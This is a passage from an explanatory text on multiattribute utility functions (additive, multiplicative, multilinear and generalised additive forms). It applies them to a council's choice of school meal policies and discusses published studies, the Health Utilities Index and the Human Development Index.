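| 0.6 and 0.6 | −0.56 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The officer with weights of 0.6 prefers the mixed outcomes, because a first success already brings most of the benefit. The officer with weights of 0.4 values each success more when the other also occurs, and so prefers all or nothing.

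K is a poor measure of how strong the interaction is. The product term is worth 0.2 at the best levels whether K is −0.56 or 1.25, though it is subtracted in the first case and added in the second. K can fall no lower than −1, where either success alone is as good as both, but it grows without bound as the weights approach zero and each success becomes useless alone.

### Keeney's multiplicative form

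Multiplying the two-attribute formula by K and adding 1 turns it into a product:

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂).

Keeney, in *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974), extended this to any number of attributes. If every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest, the utility function is either additive or satisfies

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ).

When every attribute is at its best level, all the utilities equal 1, so K must solve 1 + K = (1 + Kk₁)(1 + Kk₂) … (1 + Kkₙ). The analyst can therefore calculate K from the weights without asking another question, as long as the method used to elicit them does not force them to sum to 1.

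The officer's four probabilities, 0.50, 0.42, 0.24 and 0.18, sum to 1.34, so K lies between −1 and 0. At K = −0.6, the right-hand side is 0.7 × 0.748 × 0.856 × 0.892 = 0.3998 and the left-hand side is 0.4, so K is about −0.60. Full success on health, education and disorder at a cost of £10 million then has a utility of 0.92. Cutting the cost to £0 adds only 0.08, but the same saving adds 0.18 when everything else is at its worst. The analyst can ask the officer whether this difference seems right.

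People tend to overstate probability equivalents, which makes attributes look like substitutes. If such biases led the officer with additive preferences to answer 0.67, 0.55, 0.23 and 0.14, K would come out at about −0.8. A question without sure outcomes is safer. The analyst describes a gamble with an even chance of success on health alone or on education alone, then asks what chance of success on both, with success on neither otherwise, would be equally good. An answer of 50 per cent means the two do not interact, a higher answer means a negative interaction, and a lower one means a positive interaction.

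### Multivariate risk aversion

A preference for the mixed outcomes is a form of risk aversion that is possible only with two or more attributes. Scott Richard defined it in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions* (1975). Of the three separable forms he considered, including the additive form, only the multiplicative one with a negative constant has this property. *A Note on Multivariate Risk and Separable Utility Functions* extended his results to almost any utility function.

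Economists usually express the idea through the cross-derivative, which measures how the marginal utility of one attribute changes as the other rises. Applied work often relied on its sign without a simple account of what that sign meant for choices. *A Good Sign for Multivariate Risk Taking* (Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger 2006, published 2007) gave one by matching the signs of such derivatives to preferences between simple lotteries.

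The simplest match follows from a subtraction. Take a small gain a in admissions avoided and a small gain b in attainment. The expected utility of an even chance of both gains or neither, minus that of an even chance of one gain or the other, is

½[u(x + a, y + b) + u(x, y) − u(x + a, y) − u(x, y + b)],

which for small gains is close to ½ab times the cross-derivative. A negative cross-derivative therefore means a preference for the mixed outcomes. In the two-attribute form the cross-derivative is Kk₁k₂ times the slopes of u₁ and u₂. Both slopes are positive, so it has the same sign as K.

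Higher derivatives of the utility function describe whether a person would rather bear a risk alongside a good outcome or a bad one. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the attainment gap closes by 10 points or stays open. For one of the two results, the council must also replace a certain 50 admissions avoided with an even chance of 0 or 100, which lowers expected u₁ from 0.60 to 0.50. With both weights at 0.6, this reduces total utility by 0.06 if the gap stays open and 0.04 if it closes, so the officer would attach the health risk to the good result in education. With both weights at 0.4, the losses are reversed, and the officer would attach the risk to the bad result. Utility independence holds in both cases, because the officer would value the gamble at 40 admissions avoided for certain, whatever happened to the gap.

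Experiments on people's own consumption mostly find a preference for mixed outcomes. Von Winterfeldt found this preference for petrol and beef, and Rohde and Yu found it for outcomes at different dates. *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility, and Correlation Aversion* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) reports it among Danish adults choosing between lotteries over income at two dates.

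Health and consumption, by contrast, appeared to be complements in a study of older Americans. *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?* (Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo, 2013) used their reported happiness as a stand-in for utility and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of chronic diseases lowered the value of extra consumption by 10 to 25 per cent.

These findings may be compatible, because a happiness scale doesn't measure attitudes to gambles. Someone can enjoy money more when healthy and still prefer the lottery that rules out being both sick and poor. None of this evidence concerns officials choosing for a county, so the analyst should ask them about the sign of the interaction rather than assume it.

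### When the signs differ

A single K makes every pair of attributes interact in the same direction. That is a poor fit for an officer who thinks that schooling needs health but also dreads a year of both illness and riots. The *multilinear form* gives each combination of attributes its own constant. For the three benefits, with cost fixed, it is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + k₁₂u₁u₂ + k₁₃u₁u₃ + k₂₃u₂u₃ + k₁₂₃u₁u₂u₃.

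To find the constants, Abbas has the analyst ask for the utility of each outcome in which some attributes are at their best and the rest at their worst, then subtract the constants already found for smaller combinations. Suppose the officer gives 0.40 for full success on health alone, 0.20 for education alone and 0.25 for disorder alone. These sum to 0.85, which is less than 1, so a multiplicative function needs a positive K, about 0.62. The officer's answers for pairs of successes show the problem.

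| Full success on | Officer's answer | Sum of single successes | Multiplicative form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and education | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Health and disorder | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Education and disorder | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The multiplicative form understates the value of combining health with education and overstates the value of the other two pairs. The multilinear form fits all three, with k₁₂ = 0.10 and k₁₃ = k₂₃ = −0.05. These pair terms sum to zero and the single-attribute weights sum to 0.85, so k₁₂₃ = 1 − 0.85 = 0.15, which is a bonus for succeeding on all three attributes together.

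This form requires each single attribute, but not each group of attributes, to be utility independent of the rest. However, Ha and Haddawy note that the number of constants grows exponentially with the number of attributes. With n attributes there are 2ⁿ combinations of best and worst levels, two of which have utilities of 0 and 1 by convention. That leaves 14 constants to judge for four attributes and 1,022 for ten, while the multiplicative form needs only 4 and 10.

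The multilinear form also requires more from forecasters. In the small Warwickshire problem that Leonelli and colleagues analysed, the health panel's estimate of average health entered the additive function with a power of at most two. In the multilinear function its power reached eight, because the function multiplies four quadratic curves and health affects all four attributes.

### Overlapping groups and utility diagrams

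Most of the multilinear constants may be unnecessary. If education and disorder interact only with health, the *generalised additive form* adds one function for each interacting pair. Using the worst levels as reference points, with cost fixed, it is

u(health, education, disorder) = u(health, education, worst) + u(health, worst, disorder) − u(health, worst, worst).

The first two terms both count the value of health, so the function subtracts it once. The function can take any shape within each pair, so unlike the multiplicative and multilinear forms, it can represent an interaction that changes sign along the scale.

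Braziunas and Boutilier applied the generalised additive form to car rental, with 26 attributes and almost 62 billion possible combinations. They grouped the attributes into 13 overlapping sets of at most five, which reduced the problem to 378 numbers. Most questions concerned one set and its immediate neighbours, so a customer had to picture all 26 attributes only when putting the sets on a common scale. In simulations, a program that chose the most informative yes-or-no questions cut the loss from a wrong recommendation by at least half after 50 questions. The researchers chose the grouping themselves and regarded finding a suitable one as an unsolved problem.

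Abbas's *utility diagrams* show a different kind of dependence. Each attribute is a point. An arrow from health to education means that preferences among gambles on education may depend on health, and the absence of an arrow means that they do not. A diagram without arrows therefore represents the multilinear form, not the additive one, because health can still change how much education is worth without changing the officer's attitude to gambles on it.

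In one of Abbas's examples with four attributes, the first has a fixed curve, the curve of the second depends on the fourth, and the curves of the third and fourth may depend on all the other attributes. The function then needs one curve for a single attribute and five functions of two attributes, which comes to 116 judgements with five levels per attribute. The table compares this with the other forms for the same number of attributes and levels.

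| Form | Judgements |
|---|---|
| Additive | 16 |
| Multiplicative | 16 |
| Multilinear | 26 |
| Generalised additive, with health–education and health–disorder pairs | 48 |
| Abbas's example | 116 |
| No structure | 623 |

The additive and multiplicative forms both use three intermediate levels and one weight per attribute. Assuming additivity saves eliciting only one weight, since the fourth follows from the other three. The effort of elicitation is therefore a weak reason to prefer the additive form, although the work of combining separate expert panels may still be a strong one.

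### Leonelli and Smith's council model

Manuele Leonelli and Jim Smith built such a diagram for the Warwickshire problem in *Directed expected utility networks*. The first study of the council's decisions used an additive function for simplicity, but they wrote that discussions during elicitation showed this to be "far from ideal". The utility of education sometimes seemed to depend on health, and the utility of cost on both health and education. Health and social cohesion, which they used instead of unrest, plausibly had fixed curves. They don't report the questions that led to these conclusions, so it is hard to tell whether the officials were describing preferences or causes. Even so, the discussions are direct evidence against the additive form that Barons and colleagues still used in 2021.

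Leonelli and Smith's diagram has arrows from health to education and from both of these to cost. Because the arrows never form a loop, the utility function reduces to curves for single attributes and utilities for combinations of best and worst levels. Health and cohesion need one curve each. Education needs two, one for the worst level of health and one for the best, and cost needs four. Eliciting three points on each of these eight curves and utilities for 14 combinations takes 38 judgements. Because loops aren't allowed, the method can't represent officials whose attitude to gambles on health also depends on education. They acknowledge that this restriction may be unreasonable in some applications.

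When health is between its extremes, the model takes a weighted average of the two education curves, with more weight on the best-health curve as health improves. An official's preference between two gambles on education can therefore reverse at most once as health rises. Abbas calls this property one-switch independence and gives the example of a buyer who chooses the cheaper of two houses when poor and the other once richer. The assumption seems reasonable for pupils' health, and an analyst can test it by asking the official to choose between the same two gambles at several levels of health.

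The worked example compares expanding eligibility for free school meals, cutting it and leaving it unchanged. Each attribute is a change over two years. In the forecasts, health affects education and cohesion, while cost is independent of everything else. The calculation works backwards, averaging over one attribute at a time, and ends with a weighted sum of 16 terms. Expansion scores 0.29, no change 0.21 and a cut 0.19.

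The parameters are illustrative, and some are extreme. For example, each extra point on the health index raises cohesion by an average of 17 points. The weights also involve less interaction than the argument implies. Full success on health alone has a utility of 0.50, education alone 0.25 and both together 0.75, so the utilities are exactly additive. An official with these numbers would be indifferent between the lottery between both successes and neither, and the lottery between one success and the other. The four weights sum to 1. The effect of health on education appears only in the shape of the education curves.

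Those curves have the wrong shape for a cautious council. The utilities of health, education and cohesion are all exponentials of the form e^(δy) with δ positive, so they get steeper as y rises. An even chance of education rising or falling by 50 points is as good as a sure rise of 12 points when health is at its worst, and a sure rise of 6 points when health is at its best. The council would be risk-seeking in both cases, as it was in the additive Warwickshire model.

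The curves for cost are inconsistent with one another. When health and education are both at their worst, an even chance of costs rising by 0 or 20 is as bad as a sure rise of 7.6, so the council would rather gamble than accept a sure rise of 10, the average. When both are at their best, the same gamble is as bad as a sure rise of 11, so the council would pay more than the average to avoid it. A desperate council might behave like that, but Leonelli and Smith do not say that the officials expressed these preferences.

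The shape of the curve matters here because expansion is also the riskiest policy. With the published parameters, expansion raises education by 15.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 53, while no change lowers it by 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 26. If outcomes are normally distributed, the curve for the worst health makes expansion equivalent to a certain rise of 29.6 points and no change equivalent to a certain rise of 2.8. A risk-averse curve with the same amount of bend would make expansion equivalent to a certain rise of 1.4 points and no change equivalent to a certain fall of 3.8. Expansion would still lead on education, but by 5 points instead of 27. It is also the most expensive policy, so it might not come first overall.

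### Two public measures that multiply

The Health Utilities Index, which health economists use to compare treatments, has a multiplicative function. Its third version describes a person's health by eight attributes: vision, hearing, speech, walking, use of the hands, emotion, cognition and pain. Each has five or six levels, giving 972,000 possible states, far too many to judge one by one. Feeny, Furlong and colleagues (2002), in *Multiattribute and Single-Attribute Utility Functions for the Health Utilities Index Mark 3 System*, estimated the formula

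u = 1.371 × (b₁ × b₂ × … × b₈) − 0.371,

where each b is 1 for no impairment and falls as the impairment gets worse. Full health scores 1, death scores 0, and the worst states score below 0.

The worst levels of vision and hearing each have a b of 0.61. Either impairment alone lowers utility from 1 to 0.465, a loss of 0.535. Both together lower it to 0.14, a loss of 0.86, which is less than the 1.07 obtained by adding the two separate losses. This is a positive interaction on a scale where more is better, because sight is worth more to someone who can also hear. The index therefore gives an even chance of losing both senses or neither a higher expected utility (0.57) than the certain loss of one (0.465). Most of von Winterfeldt's subjects had the opposite preference about petrol and beef.

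Feeny and colleagues checked the formula against a separate group's direct judgements of 73 health states and found agreement of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. This supports using the index to summarise how people rate health states, but it doesn't establish that the attributes interact, because an additive formula can also fit such ratings well.

The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme uses to rank countries, combines indices of life expectancy, education and income, each running from 0 to 1. Until 2010 it was their ordinary average, so a high score on one could fully make up for a low score on another. Since then it has been their geometric mean, the cube root of their product. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 now gets 0.62, whereas the old formula gave it 0.70, the same as a country with 0.7 on all three.

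Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, objected to the trade-offs this created in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012). By his calculation, one more year of life expectancy raised the index as much as an extra 50 cents or so of yearly income per head in Zimbabwe, and nearly $9,000 in Qatar. A poor country could let its health service collapse and still improve its score with a little economic growth.

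The cause is Zimbabwe's position near the bottom of the income scale. The income index is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of income to the $163 minimum, and Zimbabwe's income was $176, so a rise of $14 would double its income index. To raise the overall index as much through health, life expectancy would have to rise from 47 to 74. If the index had taken an ordinary average of the same three scales, a year of life in Zimbabwe would have been worth about $18, while the figure for Qatar would hardly have changed. The geometric mean therefore distorted the value of a year of life most where people were poorest.

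Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi (2011), who had worked on the new index, replied in *The HDI 2010: New Controversies, Old Critiques*. They argued that the trade-off is not a price for human life. The index uses income to represent the other things people can do with it, and an extra dollar makes a far greater difference to people in a poor country than in a rich one. That explains why the figure should be lower in Zimbabwe, but not why it should be as low as 50 cents. Governments also watch their rankings, so the trade-offs can influence policy whatever the index was meant to measure.

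The components of the new index also interact less than they appear to. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so adding the logarithms of the three indices would rank countries in the same order as multiplying the indices. The two methods would give different results only for lotteries, which the index doesn't rank. When outcomes are certain, the 2010 change only changed the curvature of the three scales. Ravallion's preferred alternative, which Satya Chakravarty had proposed, also adds curved functions of the indices, but its curves don't become infinitely steep at zero.

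The council would face a similar problem if it multiplied its marginal utilities together. A programme that avoided no disorder incidents would then score zero, however many admissions it avoided. Abbas calls this condition attribute dominance, and it makes sense when the worst level of one attribute makes the others worthless, as death does. Avoiding no disorder incidents in a year doesn't make avoided admissions worthless, so the council would need Keeney's form, in which success on one attribute still adds value when the others are at their worst levels.

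## How much the simplifications change the ranking of policies

Programme A has an even chance of succeeding fully on both health and education or failing completely on both. Programme B is certain to produce marginal utilities of 0.50 for health and 0.45 for education. They cost the same and have the same effect on disorder. If the officer's utility function is additive with weights of 0.5 each, A has an expected utility of 0.500 and B has 0.475, so the council should choose A.

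Now suppose that the officer sees the two successes as substitutes, with weights of 0.6 each and K ≈ −0.56. The function then subtracts 0.2 times the product of the two marginal utilities. A still scores 0.500, because its two outcomes have utilities of 1 and 0 whatever the weights. B scores

0.6 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.525,

and the council should choose B.

If both weights equal w, the product term has a coefficient of 1 − 2w and B's utility is 0.225 + 0.5w, which reaches 0.500 at w = 0.55. The choice therefore depends on whether the officer thinks success on one attribute alone is worth more or less than a 55 per cent chance of success on both. Few people could answer that to within five percentage points, and questions that include a sure outcome tend to raise the answer.

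### What makes a choice fragile

The additive scores of A and B are close, and A's two results are extreme and always rise and fall together. Removing any one of these three features puts A ahead again.

| Change to the example | A's lead, weights of 0.5 | A's lead, weights of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | −0.025 |
| B gives only 0.30 on education | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| A gives 0.6 on both or 0.4 on both | 0.025 | 0.023 |
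| A's two results are unconnected | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The interaction term depends on the average of the product of the two marginal utilities. This average is 0.225 for B and 0.50 for A. A's figure is the sum of the product of the two average utilities (0.25) and the covariance between the utilities (0.25). An additive function leaves out the covariance. If A's results on the two attributes are independent, the covariance is zero and A stays ahead at any weights, as Ha and Haddawy's theorem implies for a programme that is no worse on either attribute.

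Food programmes often have all three features. Their effects on health and education tend to rise and fall together. The results of new programmes are highly uncertain. And a shortlist usually contains options with similar scores, because officials have already dropped the weak ones.

### Simulation studies

Reversals are easy to construct, but how often they occur is harder to establish. In *Simplified approaches for multicriteria decision making under uncertainty* (1995), Theodor Stewart, a statistician at the University of Cape Town, simulated decision makers with multiplicative preferences and compared their rankings with those from an additive function. The differences were very small, especially compared with the imprecision of any real elicitation. Getting the marginal utility functions right was by far the most important thing.

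Stewart (2005), in *Dealing with Uncertainties in MCDA*, described the errors from using the additive form as extremely small for realistic problems and substantially smaller than the errors from making the marginal functions too close to linear. Stewart concluded that the additive form is likely to be more than adequate in the vast majority of settings.

The council's first choice, between the established meals scheme and the new one, shows that the curvature of the marginal utilities can matter more than whether they are combined additively or multiplicatively. The two schemes tie when every attribute has a straight-line utility. The officer's curves put the established scheme ahead by 0.08. Switching from the additive form to the multiplicative one, with the officer's four probabilities as weights, adds only 0.03 to that lead.

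This evidence is reassuring for typical problems, but less so for a close choice between programmes whose results are correlated. It also depends on the analyst having listed the right attributes. Stewart (1996) simulated decision makers whose preferences were additive over an ideal set of criteria, while the analyst used a list that omitted some criteria or mixed them together. Violations of preferential independence can also cause substantial errors, according to the 2005 chapter.

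*Simplified models for multi-criteria decision analysis under uncertainty* (Durbach, 2010) later used simulations to test models that replaced full probability distributions with averages, variances, quantiles or scenarios. The standard for comparison was an additive utility function with the full distributions. Quantiles, which are levels that the result has a stated chance of falling below, worked best, and variances worst. The simplified models did relatively worse as the marginal functions became more curved, and errors of 10 to 30 per cent in the inputs reduced their accuracy substantially. Durbach found scenarios a relatively poor approximation, although Stewart had thought that three or five could stand in for a distribution. Durbach found them more useful for helping people understand what might happen.

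*Using expected values to simplify decision making under uncertainty* found that using averages alone generally gave acceptable results in an additive model, though some versions were highly sensitive to the shape of the preference functions.

Wrong weights distort the ranking most when the options do well on different attributes. In the earlier comparison of a health programme, an education programme and a mixed one, the mixed programme ranks first at the officer's weight of 0.40 for health. If that weight rises to 0.42 and the weight for education falls by the same amount, the health programme ties with it, and no officer can judge a weight that precisely.

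### Tests on real people

Simulated decision makers have whatever preferences the programmer gives them. Bergup and colleagues asked real ones. In the interviews about the German campus's energy supply, they described hypothetical systems that did well on some objectives and badly on others, and asked whether a strength could make up for a weakness to the extent an additive model implies. The eleven stakeholders largely rejected this. Bergup and colleagues therefore combined the scores v₁ to vₙ with a weighted power mean,

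V = (w₁v₁^γ + … + wₙvₙ^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ = 1 gives the ordinary weighted sum and lower values penalise weak scores more. They used γ = 0.2. With two equally weighted objectives, a system scoring 0.9 and 0.1 then gets 0.34 instead of 0.50, and falls behind one that scores 0.4 on both.

This apparently strong evidence against adding up scores may partly be evidence about curvature. Raising the total to the power 1/γ doesn't change the order of the options, so the power mean ranks sure outcomes exactly as an additive function with steeper curves would. Adding logarithms reproduces the ranking of the Human Development Index in the same way. Bergup and colleagues elicited curves only for the most important objectives and assumed straight lines for the rest, although most of the elicited curves flattened as performance improved. Some stakeholders may have been objecting to the straight lines.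 Their answers also concerned sure outcomes, so they do not test value independence.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) tested an even simpler function, linear in every attribute, on heart transplants in the United States. Twenty-six people from academic communities compared possible results of the national allocation system. Each result had six attributes, including years of life gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. An algorithm estimated each person's weights from about 40 comparisons. The participants then answered ten more questions, chosen at random, to test how well the estimated weights predicted their answers.

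The linear function predicted 75.8 per cent of these answers, or 80.0 per cent when answers of "too close to call" were excluded. When Zilberstein and colleagues also accepted predictions that favoured the wrong option by no more than 0.1 in utility, the figure rose to 91.2 per cent, so many of the errors were in fairly close comparisons. On the participants' average weights, the allocation policy that the researchers designed scored 0.441, a policy that maximised predicted years of life gained scored 0.430, and the current American policy scored 0.308. An error of 0.1 would leave the current policy last, but it could reverse the order of the other two, whose scores differ by only 0.011.

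Zilberstein and colleagues also gave language models written explanations from 13 of the participants. The best model predicted 79.2 per cent of that group's answers, against 82.3 per cent for the linear function, which they regard as support for linear utilities. Either the explanations contained little that the weights had missed, or the models couldn't use it. A curved or multiplicative function might still do better, since the remaining errors could come from inattention, curvature or interaction. As von Winterfeldt's review showed, good predictions of this kind are weak evidence of value independence.

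### Working with a set of weights

An analyst doesn't have to pretend that an official's weights are exact. Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021), in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, worked with every set of weights that fitted one expert's answers. The problem was an invasive crayfish, the marmorkrebs, which reproduces by cloning and had turned up in Sweden in November 2012. By the following spring nobody knew whether any had survived the winter. The authorities had six options:

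- do nothing except inform the public;
- remove crayfish by fishing;
- drain the water and remove them by hand;
- drain, dredge and sieve;
- drain and use a biocide;
- drain and raise the pH.

The expert scored each option from 1 to 4, where 4 is best, on its effect on other species, how long the effect would last, its feasibility and its cost. Sahlin and colleagues took a weighted sum of the scores, with weights k₁ to k₄, and acknowledged that this restricts the preferences the model can represent.

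In ordinary swing weighting, the expert would have judged outcomes with every attribute but one at its worst, which are unnatural for this problem. Instead, the expert compared small departures from a realistic reference outcome. The worst was a fall in feasibility from 3 (minor obstacles) to 1 (large controversy), which lowers utility by 2k₃. Another was a one-point fall in the score for effect on species, which lowers utility by k₁.

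The expert preferred the certain harm to species to a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the controversy, and otherwise the reference outcome. When the chance of controversy was only 35 per cent, the expert preferred the gamble. The first answer means that k₁ is at most 0.60 × 2k₃, and the second that it is at least 0.35 × 2k₃. Together with similar answers about duration and cost, this gives

0.7k₃ ≤ k₁ ≤ 1.2k₃,
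0.8k₃ ≤ k₂ ≤ k₃,
0.04k₃ ≤ k₄ ≤ 0.1k₃.

The weights must also sum to 1. Each of the three ratios has a lower and an upper limit, so the set of allowed weights has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 corners. An option's expected utility is a weighted sum, so its highest and lowest values occur at corners, and the computer needs to check only those eight.

Sahlin and colleagues combined the weights with ranges for the probabilities. For example, the chance that crayfish were present before the search ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and the chance that fishing would eradicate them ranged from 0.05 to 0.25. They rejected an option if its highest possible expected utility was below another option's lowest. This eliminated the biocide and the higher pH, even though the biocide was certain to work. When they repeated the comparison with the chances of presence and detection fixed at each extreme in turn, they also rejected dredging.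 That left doing nothing, fishing, and draining with removal by hand.

The case against dredging is marginal. If crayfish were very likely to be present and hard to detect, the published scores give dredging a best case of about 2.30 and fishing a worst case of about 2.28, so dredging should also narrowly avoid being ruled out.

Comparing whole ranges can also fail to rule out an inferior option. Doing nothing and fishing have the same scores on all four attributes, but only fishing has any chance of removing the crayfish. Fishing is therefore better under any one set of weights and probabilities whenever crayfish may be present. The ranges overlap only because fishing under unfavourable assumptions can score lower than doing nothing under favourable ones. Sweden did nothing, and nobody has found the species there since. Sahlin and colleagues conclude that fishing would have been the better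 choice. Comparing the two options under the same assumptions supports this conclusion, provided that fishing costs no more than doing nothing. Both options fell into the lowest cost band, below 50,000 kronor, which could hide a difference.

If officials refuse to give weights, the analyst can draw thousands of sets of weights at random and count how often each option ranks first. Durbach describes this method, stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, as useful in highly antagonistic political situations. In simulations, *Modelling uncertainty in stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* found that limited information about preferences was enough to approximate the ranking from a full multiplicative model fairly well.

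The share of random draws in which a programme comes first is not the chance that it is right for the council. Suppose the council's weights for health and education must sum to 0.72 and every split is equally likely. The health and education programmes each come first in 42 per cent of the draws, and the mixed programme in only 17 per cent. But the mixed programme never comes last, and it is the best at the officer's own weights.

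### A sensitivity routine

Suppose a pilot raises the new meals scheme's chance of working well from 50 to 65 per cent. The council can then check whether its simplifications affect the choice.

1. *Rank the options with the officer's own answers.* Before the pilot, the officer's curves and weights gave the established scheme 0.608 and the new one 0.526. The officer's direct judgements were 0.60 and 0.525, so the function represents them well. After the pilot, the new scheme scores 0.633 and takes the lead.
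2. *Vary the values of c, first singly and then together.* The ranges should cover both the officer's imprecision and the known biases of the questions.
3. *Vary the weights* within limits the officer accepts, comparing the two schemes under the same weights each time.
4. *Vary K* by letting the weights sum to more or less than 1.
5. *Note every change of rank,* and go back to the officer only about the judgements that cause one.

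The table gives the results. Scores are comparable only within a row. The last column gives the chance of working well at which the two schemes would tie.

| Assumptions | Established | New | Tie at |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer's answers, additive | 0.608 | 0.633 | 62% |
| Swing score for disorder raised from 40 to 100 | 0.610 | 0.626 | 63% |
| c for health raised by half | 0.628 | 0.640 | 63% |
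| All three values of c halved | 0.547 | 0.613 | 56% |
| All three values of c raised by half | 0.664 | 0.651 | 67% |
| The officer's four probabilities as weights, K ≈ −0.60 | 0.683 | 0.672 | 67% |
| The last two changes together | 0.734 | 0.689 | 72% |

More interviews about weights would waste the officer's time, because with the other scores unchanged, the established scheme would not rank first until disorder's swing score reached nearly 340, compared with 100 for health.

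Increasing all three values of c by about a third is enough to change the ranking, whereas any one of them alone would have to roughly double. For the joint increase, the officer would only have had to answer 37 admissions, 3.1 points and 1.3 incidents instead of 40, 3.5 and 1.5. Stewart warns that varying one number at a time can miss such combinations, and here it would suggest that curvature doesn't matter either. All three values could be too low together, because a bias in how the analyst asks the questions would probably affect all three answers.

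The interaction also changes the ranking if the weights sum to more than about 1.24. The officer's four probabilities summed to 1.34, but this sum may be too high. The next interview should therefore repeat the questions about curvature and interaction, this time without sure outcomes.

If the officer's answers still leave the ranking open, the council can look at how much is at stake. The new scheme's lead is worth about £2 million under the officer's additive function, while the established scheme's lead is worth about £1 million with K ≈ −0.60. The council can also re-examine the forecast. The chance of success at which the two schemes tie ranges only from 56 to 72 per cent across all the rows, and a small pilot's estimate of the new scheme's chance could easily be wrong by that much. A larger pilot may then be more useful than another interview. If its estimate were 80 per cent, the new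 scheme would rank first in every row, and the officer would not need to answer more questions about c or K.
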